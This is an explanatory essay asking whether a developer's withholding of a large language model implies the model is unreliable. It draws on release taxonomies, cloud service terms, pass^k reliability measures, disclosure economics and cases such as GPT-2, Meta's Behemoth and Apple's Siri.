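# Does withholding a large language model from the public mean it is too unstable for production use?

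## What withholding a model means, and what "too unstable" could mean

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People use these models to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, act as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, such as editing files or changing a booking. Developers usually sell access to their models, but occasionally a company announces a model and withholds it. Withholding here means keeping a finished or nearly finished model from general availability, where any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use it. The company may let nobody outside use the model, or it may allow restricted access, meaning that only people or organisations that the developer chooses or a government approves can use it.

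One might infer from such decisions that a withheld model is too unstable for production use, that is, for running inside a live product or business process where failures have serious consequences. This general inference seems to have no prominent advocate in print. Published doubts about withheld models often concern the developer's motives instead. When the American company OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, some researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt, as The Decoder recalls in *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. The same article quotes the developer Simon Willison, who calls talk of a model too dangerous to release "a great way to build buzz", though he expected the caution to be warranted for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the best-known recent example. People who suspect a stunt think the danger is exaggerated, but they can still believe that the model works perfectly well.

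The inference still has some support, because cloud providers' terms of service link restricted access with instability.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, sorted the ways of releasing a model into six levels. They run from fully closed, through staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable access, to fully open. In commercial practice, the main steps are internal use, a preview for partners, a paid API, a consumer product and downloadable weights.

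At the closed end, only the developer's own staff can use the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was using an unreleased model, Model 2, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). A company's own software development is a business process in which failures cost money, so Model 2 was arguably in production use without ever having been on sale. However, Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without meaning to release, and a developer's own engineers can tolerate faults that paying customers would not accept.

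In a partner preview, the developer chooses the users, often under a contract, and can withdraw access. An API (application programming interface) lets customers' own software send requests to the model on the developer's machines and receive the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of this kind of access. It separately lists models that customers can also fine-tune, or train further for their own needs, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. A consumer product such as ChatGPT gives users a chat window, where they can do little except type and read.

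Making the weights downloadable is the largest step. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer if it is powerful enough. The safety report's examples are Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. The developer can no longer monitor what people do with the model, and, as Solaiman notes, users can more easily weaken or switch off its safety controls. Full openness also includes releasing the training data and the code.

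The steps differ in how much control the developer gives up. They don't indicate the model's quality, because a developer can publish the weights of a mediocre research model and withhold an excellent one. The steps can also overlap, since two products with the same weights may differ in their filters, price and permissions.

### What a preview label and a service agreement promise

Google Cloud describes its preview offerings as ready for customers to test but not necessarily complete. They have no service-level agreement, and Google intends them only for test environments unless it states otherwise. The average preview lasts about six months. Generally available products are open to all customers and "ready for production use". Google also has a less common, invitation-only early-access stage, and warns that features at that stage "may be unstable", may change in ways that break customers'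 software, and may never be released. Microsoft has stricter terms for its cloud service, Azure. It forbids the use of early-access previews in production, and warns that preview models may behave unexpectedly, produce more harmful content, or be easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards).

Someone who takes "selected partners only" to mean "unstable" is therefore reading the phrase as cloud providers ordinarily use it, and for a new database feature would often be right. But a company writes these terms once for a whole class of products. They state what the company does not promise and include no test results for any particular model. Limited access also doesn't always mean that a product isn't ready. In its terms for Google Maps Platform, Google calls generally available products "production ready" and adds that some of them may be offered only to a limited group of customers.

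A service-level agreement is a contract about whether a service responds, with money back if it does not. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* defines downtime as more than 5% of requests ending in a server-side error. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, which covers a wider set of machine-learning services, counts as errors only valid requests that return status code 500 or 503, the codes for a server that has failed or is unavailable. For several of those services, Google credits 10% of the month's bill if uptime falls below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, and 50% below 95%. A fluent, prompt but wrong answer is a successful request under this definition, so general availability with a full service agreement does not show that a model's answers are right.

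### Four meanings of "unstable"

The word "unstable" can blur several distinctions, including the one between whether a server responds and whether the response is correct. The inference from withholding to instability is most naturally read as a claim about output reliability, meaning how consistently a model gives correct results when someone repeats a task or varies it slightly. A model with poor output reliability may total an invoice correctly on Monday and get the same invoice wrong on Tuesday. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) uses "reliability" in this sense and expressly distinguishes it from server stability.

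Behavioural safety is how rarely a model takes harmful or unauthorised actions while carrying out a task. It differs from task success, since an agent may reach the right result by reading files it had no permission to open, or fail at its task without harming anything. A buyer can tolerate many wrongly sorted lists but very few unrequested deletions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness (whether it still works when conditions change), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its success) and safety (whether its failures do only limited damage). They average the first three into an overall score but leave safety out, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would otherwise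 appear reliable.

A model can also have weak resistance to misuse, meaning that its safeguards (filters, refusal training and monitoring) are poor at stopping people who want to do harm. "Unstable" describes this badly, because a model that does exactly what its user asks every time may be dangerous in a fraudster's hands for that very reason. OpenAI said of GPT-2 in November 2019 that people are more likely to misuse text generators as the output becomes more reliable and coherent.

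Service stability, finally, is whether the system that runs the model stays up and responds on time. It depends on computing capacity and the software around the model. On 27 February 2026, customers of Google's Gemini models saw raised error rates for one hour and 58 minutes. According to the company's preliminary account, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google incident* (2026), the cause was a configuration change in a safety-filtering service that all Gemini models share. The fault was outside the models themselves, so it affected versions 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0.

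Engineers also call a training run unstable when the model's measured error suddenly jumps or stops falling while computers are still adjusting its weights. This is separate from whether the finished model is stable, since a run can go badly for a week and, after repairs, still produce a dependable model.

A developer might withhold a model over any of the four. If the reason is too few servers, or filters that a determined user can bypass, "it was too unstable to release" is true only in a sense that the person drawing the inference probably did not mean.

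### Why a good average can hide an unreliable model

Output reliability is hard to judge from a published score. Suppose a model completes a task correctly in 90% of runs, and a failure in one run does not change the chance of failure in the next. The chance that it succeeds in all of eight runs is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. A firm that runs the task eight times a day would therefore have fewer than half its days free of errors.

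Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) named this quantity pass^k in *τ-bench*. It is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. As k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises. For the 90% model, pass^8 is 43% while pass@8 is 99.999999%. Which measure matters depends on whether anyone checks the output. A programmer with an automatic test can run the model eight times and keep a version that passes, so pass@k is the relevant measure. Pass^k is more relevant to customer service, where each customer needs a correct answer the first time.

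Yao and colleagues tried the measure on simulated help desks for a shop and an airline. An agent had to apply the firm's rules while talking to a customer played by another language model. A run succeeded only if the database ended in the one correct state and the agent had told the customer everything required. On the shop tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but it succeeded in all eight runs of the same task only about 25% of the time.

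That 25% is bad news for a shop, but it is also far better than the simple calculation would give, since 0.61 to the eighth power is only about 2%. The likely explanation is that tasks differ: the model nearly always manages some and nearly always fails others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) puts this generally. Let p be the success rate under some condition that a set of runs has in common, such as the task. If the runs are independent once that condition is fixed, then

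pass^k = average of (p^k) ≥ (average of p)^k.

On that assumption, 43% is therefore the lowest possible pass^8 for a model with a 90% average. If the model always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, its average and pass^8 are both 90%. If it always solves half the tasks and solves the other half in 80% of runs, its average is still 90% but its pass^8 is about 58%. These differences matter to a firm using the model. It can learn which tasks the model never solves and give those to a person, but if failures are random, it has to check everything.

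Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference directly. They take the model's success rate p on each task over repeated runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always solves it or always fails it, 0.64 if the model solves it 90% of the time, and 0 if the model solves it half the time. A model that failed every task every time would get a perfect consistency score, so the measure has to be used alongside accuracy.

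Published scores seldom allow such a calculation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that much related work reports only the single-try success rate, too often from a single run. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that financial firms use repeated runs, report each kind of failure separately instead of giving one composite score, and set minimum results before the runs begin. Newer models still do worse when they have to succeed repeatedly. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered elementary questions correctly 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged 86% when all sixteen tries at a question had to be right. A high score at a model's announcement is therefore weak evidence that the model is fit for production, whether or not the developer then sells it.

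### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and the model could continue almost any opening with a page or more of coherent prose. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

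OpenAI then released the model in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) with the announcement in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of figures are in use. During those months, four research institutions, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, signed agreements to study the model. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe what they and OpenAI learned.

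Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2. The first study used only the most readable outputs, selected by hand. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand selection, credibility rose less between the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. OpenAI's post on the full release reported credibility scores, out of 10, of 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The small last increase made the company more inclined to release the largest version.

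The detection results were less reassuring. A simple classifier distinguished GPT-2's unrestricted output from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95% on the largest model, but the company judged that too low for the detector to be used on its own. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and showed that it could produce propaganda for each.

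OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had watched public forums and found talk of spam and phishing but no working code. This evidence is limited because, as Solaiman and colleagues concede, states and skilled criminals are hard to observe. OpenAI also published the finding together with the full model, so it covers the nine months of staged release but not what people did with the largest version afterwards.

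GPT-2 was unreliable by any production standard, but it could still be good enough for misuse. In the post announcing that it would withhold the model, OpenAI reported repetitive text, sudden changes of subject and descriptions of fires burning under water. Even on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit, the model produced a reasonable sample only about half the time. If the samples were independent, eight in a row would all be reasonable about 0.4% of the time, which is far too rarely for a product that shows every sample to customers. A forger, however, can discard the failures, and the chance of at least one reasonable sample in eight is 99.6%.

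The later release suggests that OpenAI was not using misuse as a cover for unreliability. When it published the 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, OpenAI reported findings on credibility, misuse, detection and bias, but mentioned no repair to the output. It also described the model's unreliability in the announcement, which a company trying to hide the fault would be unlikely to do. The case does not fully apply to commercial models, because OpenAI was publishing weights for researchers and had promised nothing to customers. A developer with paying customers has more reason to hold back a model that fails half the time.

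Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, complained instead that the staged release was of little use because others could replicate the work so easily, though she thought it might be valuable as a precedent. Within months, students had built their own versions, and one group published its copy.

Solaiman, looking at releases up to 2022, found that developers more often closed or limited access to language models after GPT-2, especially large companies with powerful systems. The Decoder describes an industry that gave up on holding models back and chose to test them, add safeguards and then release them. The two accounts are compatible because a company can keep a model's weights private while letting customers use it. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, by selling access through an API without ever publishing the weights. Withholding a model meant not publishing its weights in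 2019, but with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 it meant that ordinary customers could not buy access either.

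## How much withholding can tell an outsider

An outsider who hears that a developer has withheld a model has rarely seen the developer's full test results. The outsider can still compare two frequencies: how often developers withhold unstable models, and how often they withhold stable ones. "Unstable" here means that the model has poor output reliability. Bayes' rule combines the two frequencies with a prior, which is the probability that the outsider gave to instability before hearing the news:

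P(unstable | withheld) = P(withheld | unstable) × P(unstable) ÷ [P(withheld | unstable) × P(unstable) + P(withheld | stable) × P(stable)]

The vertical bar means "given that". The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose 30 of every 100 finished models are unstable, and developers withhold 60% of those, or 18. If they also withhold 20% of the 70 stable models, or 14, then 18 of the 32 withheld models (56%) are unstable. If they instead withhold half of the stable models, or 35, then 18 of the 53 withheld models (34%) are unstable. Developers withhold the same share of unstable models in both cases, but in the second, learning that a model was withheld raises an outsider's estimate of the chance that it is unstable only from 30% to 34%.

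*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) states the rule in odds, which makes it easier to use. The odds after the news equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of withholding if the model is unstable divided by the probability if it is stable. A prior of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. If unstable models are withheld 60% of the time and stable ones 20%, the ratio is 3 and the odds become 9 to 7, which is 56% again. The table keeps the invented 30% and 60% and varies only how often stable models are withheld.

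| Share of stable models that developers withhold | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a withheld model is unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 100% |
| 20% | 3 | 56% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 34% |
| 60% | 1 | 30% |
| 80% | 0.75 | 24% |

In the last row, withholding is evidence that the model works. This could happen if developers withhold models mostly because they fear misuse. Misuse becomes more likely as output becomes more reliable, as OpenAI said of GPT-2.

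Under the same assumptions, a model's release is also weak evidence that it is stable. If developers withhold 20% of stable models, 12 of the 68 models they release are unstable, or 18%. If they withhold half of the stable models, 12 of the 47 they release are unstable, or 26%.

Sometimes the outsider knows of another cause, such as a government order that would have kept the model off the market whatever its quality. A stable model and an unstable one were then equally certain to be withheld, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Milgrom calls such news neutral. An outsider who had raised the probability of instability to 56% should return to the prior of 30%, but no lower, because the order gives no information about whether the model works.

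This reasoning holds only if the order was enough by itself to keep the model from the public and officials did not issue it because of the model's faults. If the developer had already withheld the model for three months before the order arrived, those months still count as evidence of instability. A company's own explanation for withholding a model also carries less weight than an order, because a company with a bad model could give the same explanation.

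### The argument that silence marks the worst product

The best theoretical support for the inference is an economic result often called the disclosure theorem or the unravelling argument. It implies that sellers of good products do not stay silent about them, which would put the outsider in the table's first row. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or make a vague claim such as "at least three apples", but may not lie. If the box is labelled "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, they should conclude that it is empty.

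In a simplified example, products come in five equally common grades, from 1 to 5. Buyers compete with one another and so pay a price equal to the quality they expect, as Georgiadis assumes for students in *Module 13*.

1. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average grade and pay 3.
2. Sellers of grades 4 and 5 can get more by proving their grade, so they do.
3. Only grades 1, 2 and 3 are now silent, and buyers pay 2 for a silent seller's product. Grade 3 therefore speaks up.
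4. The silent average drops to 1.5, and grade 2 speaks up.
5. Only grade 1 is left, so buyers can identify it by its silence.

In Milgrom's account, a salesman chooses which facts to report to a buyer. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything left out is unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than to reveal everything. Grossman remarks that this result is fairly obvious when many sellers compete. More surprisingly, it also holds for a monopolist with a new product and no repeat customers, who has the most to gain from misleading people. A developer with a new kind of model is in a similar position.

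If this described the market for language models, an outsider could assume the worst about any developer that had not demonstrated its model's reliability. But the argument depends on several assumptions:

- The seller knows the product's quality, and buyers know that the seller knows.
- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- Buyers can check what the seller states, and the seller cannot lie.
- Buyers agree on which products are better and will pay more for them.
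- Buyers notice silence, think about the seller's motives and can take in everything the seller might report.

Some of these fit language models poorly. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can easily check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A model's score on a public test is more like the diamond's weight, while a promise that the model is "reliable enough for your claims department" is closer to the doctor's claim, at least until the department has tried the model on its own work.

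How much an omission tells buyers also depends on how many facts they can absorb. When a buyer can take in only some of the facts, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a developer has forty comparable test results and room to announce ten, buyers should assume that each of the other thirty is no better than the worst of the ten. That is much milder than assuming that all thirty are terrible. A missing reliability score is therefore only modest evidence against a model if the announcement had room for few results.

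Grossman's second argument is about products whose quality a seller cannot prove in advance. The seller can offer a warranty against breakdown, and buyers will take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of low quality. This helps little here, because the standard cloud service agreements don't cover wrong answers even for models on general sale, so the lack of a warranty doesn't separate good models from bad ones. Grossman also assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, whereas a language model's failures depend partly on what its users ask and how.

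### Costly tests and sellers who do not know

Once disclosure costs something, silence no longer identifies only the worst product. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, is one of the standard treatments of this case. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, buyers pay the quality they expect, and proving quality costs the seller 0.2. Sellers above some threshold t will pay to disclose, and those below it will stay silent. Silent products then range evenly from 0 to t, so buyers pay t/2 for them. A seller exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

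t − 0.2 = t/2, which gives t = 0.4.

Silent sellers therefore make up 40% of the market, and their average quality is 0.2. A seller with quality 0.5 discloses because it keeps 0.3 after the cost of disclosure, more than the 0.2 a silent seller receives. A seller with quality 0.3 would keep only 0.1, so it stays silent. Silence is still bad news, because the average quality across the whole market is 0.5, but a buyer who assumed that every silent seller had quality 0 would be wrong about nearly all of them.

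Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is best for society, but cautioned that this seems to depend on sellers being unable to misrepresent their products. The example gives some intuition for the result. Buyers pay 0.5 on average with or without disclosure, so sellers who spend 0.2 each on proof only move money from other sellers to themselves. A seller who doesn't spend it may be acting sensibly.

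The theorem also weakens if buyers doubt that the seller knows the quality. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One explanation in the literature that followed is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has no forecast, so managers can withhold bad news without revealing that they have it.

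To see the size of the effect, make disclosure free again but suppose that half of all sellers have never measured their product's quality. These sellers have nothing to disclose, and their products average 0.5. An informed seller discloses if the quality is above t and otherwise stays silent. The threshold now equals the average quality of all silent products:

t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × t × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t), which gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

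When a seller discloses nothing, buyers should expect a quality of 0.41, not far below the market average of 0.5. If 80% of sellers had measured their quality, buyers should expect 0.31. The surer buyers are that a seller has measured its quality, the lower the quality they should infer from silence.

A developer may not know how good its own model is. If it has run each public test only once, it has learned nothing about the model's consistency, and it may also have no idea how the model will perform on an insurer's forms or a hospital's records. That ignorance could be a good reason not to sell the model yet, but the model would then be better described as "not known to be stable" than as "unstable".

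### Selling a model and disclosing its quality

The theorem is about disclosure, whereas withholding a model is a decision about who may use it. In Grossman's market, the silent seller still wants to sell, and stays silent hoping to get more for the apples than they are worth. A developer that lets no customer use its model earns no revenue from it, so silence cannot raise the price. Investors are a partial exception, since a company might raise money from them on the reputation of a model they cannot try.

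A developer can disclose a great deal about a model it does not sell, as OpenAI did when it described GPT-2's faults. Outsiders can also test such a model themselves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. Mozilla used the same model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before any public release. Both results show that the model could do difficult work, but not how often it failed along the way, so they resemble pass@k more than pass^k.

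A developer can also sell a model while disclosing little about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated their models' risks before release and reported the results on release. Companies disclosed more about capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to advertise. These findings concern risk, not output reliability, but they show that customers can buy a model without knowing whether its developer evaluated it for risks or what the results were.

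The theorem therefore gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious of missing test results, especially if they know the results exist. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses what the public might learn when outside evaluators review a developer. The options are nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report. A contract could also let the developer block publication of the findings but require it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Outsiders could then no longer assume that the developer had no results to share, so its silence would look worse. The silence would still not be conclusive, because a developer might block a report that contained trade secrets or described security holes.

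Release is arguably the most convincing form of disclosure, since customers can then run whatever tests they like, so part of the theorem still applies. But the cost of disclosure then includes every cost of release to the developer, such as computing capacity, harm from misuse and whatever rivals learn. In the example with quality between 0 and 1, a cost of 0.5 or more would keep every seller silent. Silent products would then average 0.5, the same as the whole market, so an outsider could infer nothing about quality from withholding.

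### Why a developer might hold back a model that works

Three economics papers from 2026 study AI developers' release and disclosure decisions. None treats unreliable output as a reason for withholding, so they are useful for thinking about how often developers might withhold stable models.

Landolt and colleagues describe a game with three players: a laboratory, a defender who patches software and an adversary who attacks it. The laboratory has a new AI model that would help both of the others. It can release the model to both at once, give the defender a head start of some number of weeks, or give it to neither. Its payoff is

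defender's welfare − (cost of each week's delay × weeks of delay).

Releasing the model to both sides at once helps the defender little. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the adversary needs only a working attack. A head start gives the defender time to finish these steps. The researchers applied the game to four steps between successive models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, and redrew their uncertain estimates 150 times for each step. A head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws, and the percentage was highest for Mythos Preview. The best head start was also longer when the new model improved more on the old one. In this game, a laboratory therefore has more reason to restrict a model that succeeds more often at security work.

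These percentages come from the game, not from counts of real decisions. The game assumes that the laboratory cares about the defender's welfare, and the researchers set the penalty for delay within the range where a head start can be worthwhile. A panel of simulated security experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated what each AI model can do. Still, the game gives a coherent reason why developers might withhold well over half of the stable models that are good at hacking. It gives no reason to keep a model from everyone, because a defender without access gains no advantage over the adversary.

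Commercial motives can also favour restriction. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a private laboratory's payoff as its profit minus the share of the resulting harm that it bears itself. Restriction can protect subscription revenue, usage data, users' dependence on the company and control over the products that others build. Commey points out that the company keeps these benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. However, most of them better explain why a company would sell access while keeping its weights private than why it would turn customers away altogether, since it earns no subscriptions from people it refuses to serve.

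Commey also says that a company may release a model too freely because wide use establishes a technical standard or undercuts a competitor's product, while other people are harmed by its misuse. Motives like these could lead a company to release a model that is not very reliable, which is another reason to treat release as weak evidence of quality.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that finds evidence that its work has produced a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders, but a rival can also infer from it that the laboratory has made progress, and may speed up in response. This cost is greatest for the leading laboratories because they have a more valuable lead to lose. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of the advanced laboratories that find such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others.

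In this example, silence is therefore slight evidence that a laboratory is advanced. Of the laboratories that find a hazard, 70% are advanced. Of those that find one and say nothing, the published figures imply that about 73% are. Ding studies warnings about danger, not claims about reliability, so the numbers do not transfer directly to withheld models. But the example does show that the order in the disclosure theorem, where the best sellers speak first, can reverse when speaking hurts the best sellers most.

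### Giving up revenue as a sign of caution

Outsiders might also learn something about the developer from its decision to withhold a model. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence proposed that talented workers pursue higher education partly to signal their talent to employers, as Milgrom recounts. The signal works if education is difficult or expensive enough for less talented workers that they do not find it worth pursuing. By the same logic, a company that gives up revenue to prevent harm may show that it is more cautious than its competitors.

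Another invented example shows when withholding a model reveals caution. Suppose a company would lose $100 million in earnings by withholding a model for some months. A cautious company would give up as much as $150 million to avoid the harm the model might do, and a careless one only $20 million. The cautious company withholds the model, the careless one sells it, and outsiders can tell them apart. Now suppose that announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell brings publicity worth $90 million. Withholding the model then costs only $10 million on balance, so the careless company withholds it too, and outsiders can't tell which company is cautious.

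Ding reaches a similar conclusion about warnings. If a laboratory's only gain from a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory, its willingness to make sacrifices to issue the warning shows that the warning reduces risk overall. This inference no longer holds if the laboratory also gains publicity or a subsidy, because it may be issuing the warning for that reward. In Ding's numerical example, warnings lower the probability of an accident by 0.02 percentage points when the outside reward is moderate. When the reward is large, they raise it by 0.08 points because they more often provoke the rival into accelerating. Ding notes that OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing", which amounts to a claim that publicity made up for the sacrifice.

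Even if withholding a model brings no publicity, the company may be giving up less than it appears to. A company without enough computing capacity to serve the model could not have earned the full $100 million. A model that fails too often to sell well might have earned only $15 million, in which case even the careless company would withhold it and could claim to be acting out of caution. An outsider therefore cannot use the amount given up to show that a model works, because that amount depends on how well the model would have sold.

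## Held back because it did not work well enough: Behemoth, Siri and LaMDA

Meta, Apple and Google have each held back a language model, or a product built on one, because it performed worse than they wanted. Apple's case best fits the inference that a withheld model is too unstable for production, since its new version of the Siri voice assistant failed too often. Meta's Behemoth seems to have fallen short of the company's expectations, but it was not necessarily erratic. Google worried about LaMDA's factual errors, and also about the harm they would do to its reputation.

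### Behemoth, the model Meta abandoned

On 5 April 2025 Meta released the weights of two language models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a much larger third model, Llama 4 Behemoth. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Behemoth was still training but already scored higher on several mathematics and science tests than Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

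Meta was also using Behemoth to teach its smaller models, a technique called distillation. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the word that came next in a text. In distillation, the smaller model also learns to copy the probabilities that the larger one gives to each possible next word. These contain more information than the correct word alone, for example that "couch" would have fit nearly as well as "sofa". Meta trained Maverick this way and reported substantial improvements in its test results. A model can be useful for distillation even if it would make a poor product, because customers don't see its answers and the smaller model also learns from the real text.

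Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away* summarises a May 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta first planned to release Behemoth in April at LlamaCon, its developer conference, then in June, and then in "fall or later". Meta's engineers were reportedly struggling to improve the model much, and some people at the company questioned whether it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) adds that staff doubted the model would live up to Meta's earlier claims. Nusca's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date and did not comment on the report.

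In July the *New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests. Teams had stopped testing the model after Meta announced a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose leaders had discussed dropping Behemoth and developing a model with private weights, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*. In August the newspaper reported that the group had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025).

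None of these reports mentions a model that gets a task right one day and wrong the next. Their main complaint is that Behemoth improved too little, which compares it with other models but doesn't measure consistency. Cost makes this complaint more serious. For each token (a word or part of a word), Behemoth uses 288 billion of its nearly two trillion parameters, while Maverick uses 17 billion. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the parameters in use, so Behemoth needs about 17 times as much. If, to invent some numbers, Maverick always solved the same 80% of a customer's tasks and Behemoth always solved the same 84%, Behemoth would be better and perfectly consistent, but few customers would pay 17 times as much for it.

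Instability remains possible because "poor internal performance" could include inconsistent answers, and Meta's announcement gave no results for repeated runs. The new leadership's preference for a different kind of model may also have contributed to the decision. A Meta spokesperson quoted in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* said of the company's general practice, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically".

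The two models that Meta did release, Scout and Maverick, also had quality problems. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a senior engineer, acknowledged "reports of mixed quality across different services", according to SiliconANGLE. Meta also admitted that it had submitted a specially optimised version to a public leaderboard instead of the one people could download. In April 2025, then, their release was not a good reason to trust them more than Behemoth.

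### Avocado, delayed for being behind

Meta's next major model, code-named Avocado, ran into a similar problem. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had postponed its release from that month to at least May. According to the passage quoted in Gruber (2026), Avocado beat Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5 in internal tests but did worse than Gemini 3.0, which Google had released in November. It was behind the leading models in reasoning, coding and writing. A Reuters source also placed it between the two Gemini versions and expected a launch in May or June, according to *Meta pushes AI model ‘Avocado’ rollout to May or later, NYT reports* (2026). Meta's leaders discussed temporarily licensing Gemini but made no decision, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*.

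If these reports are right, Avocado was arguably good enough for production use when Meta postponed it. Businesses were still using Gemini 2.5 in February 2026, when Google's outage affected it. A model can outperform a product already on sale and still be less consistent, but nobody reported that fault in Avocado, whose problem was that it would have looked second-rate beside newer models.

Meta launched the model on 8 April under the name Muse Spark, less than four weeks after the reports and ahead of the dates in them. *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google* (Abdullahi, 2026) identifies it as the former Avocado. Either Meta changed its plans or the sources were wrong about the date. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark was competitive with leading models on many of Meta's published tests but did not beat them on every test. Meta had not waited until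 the model was ahead of its rivals. By July, outside developers could use the newest version through an API, and in October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, Meta, 2026).

### Siri, which worked two-thirds to 80% of the time

At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple announced a more capable Siri that would use information from a person's messages and emails, understand what was on the screen, and take actions inside apps. In March 2025 Apple admitted that these features were "going to take us longer than we thought", but gave no real explanation or new date, as 9to5Mac complained.

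Within days, Bloomberg obtained details of an internal meeting at which Robby Walker, a senior Siri executive, told staff that Apple had delayed the features because of their quality. They worked properly only "up to two-thirds to 80% of the time", according to the passage quoted by Willison (2025). Walker also said that competitors might have launched such features "in this state or worse".

This is about as close as a public case comes to "too unstable for production use". If each request succeeds or fails independently, someone who makes three requests has a 30% to 51% chance of getting all three done correctly. The assistant can act on a person's behalf, so a failure may send a message to the wrong person. The leaked figures do not show whether failures were unpredictable or the same requests failed every time. If the same requests failed every time, Apple could have released the assistant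 without support for them.

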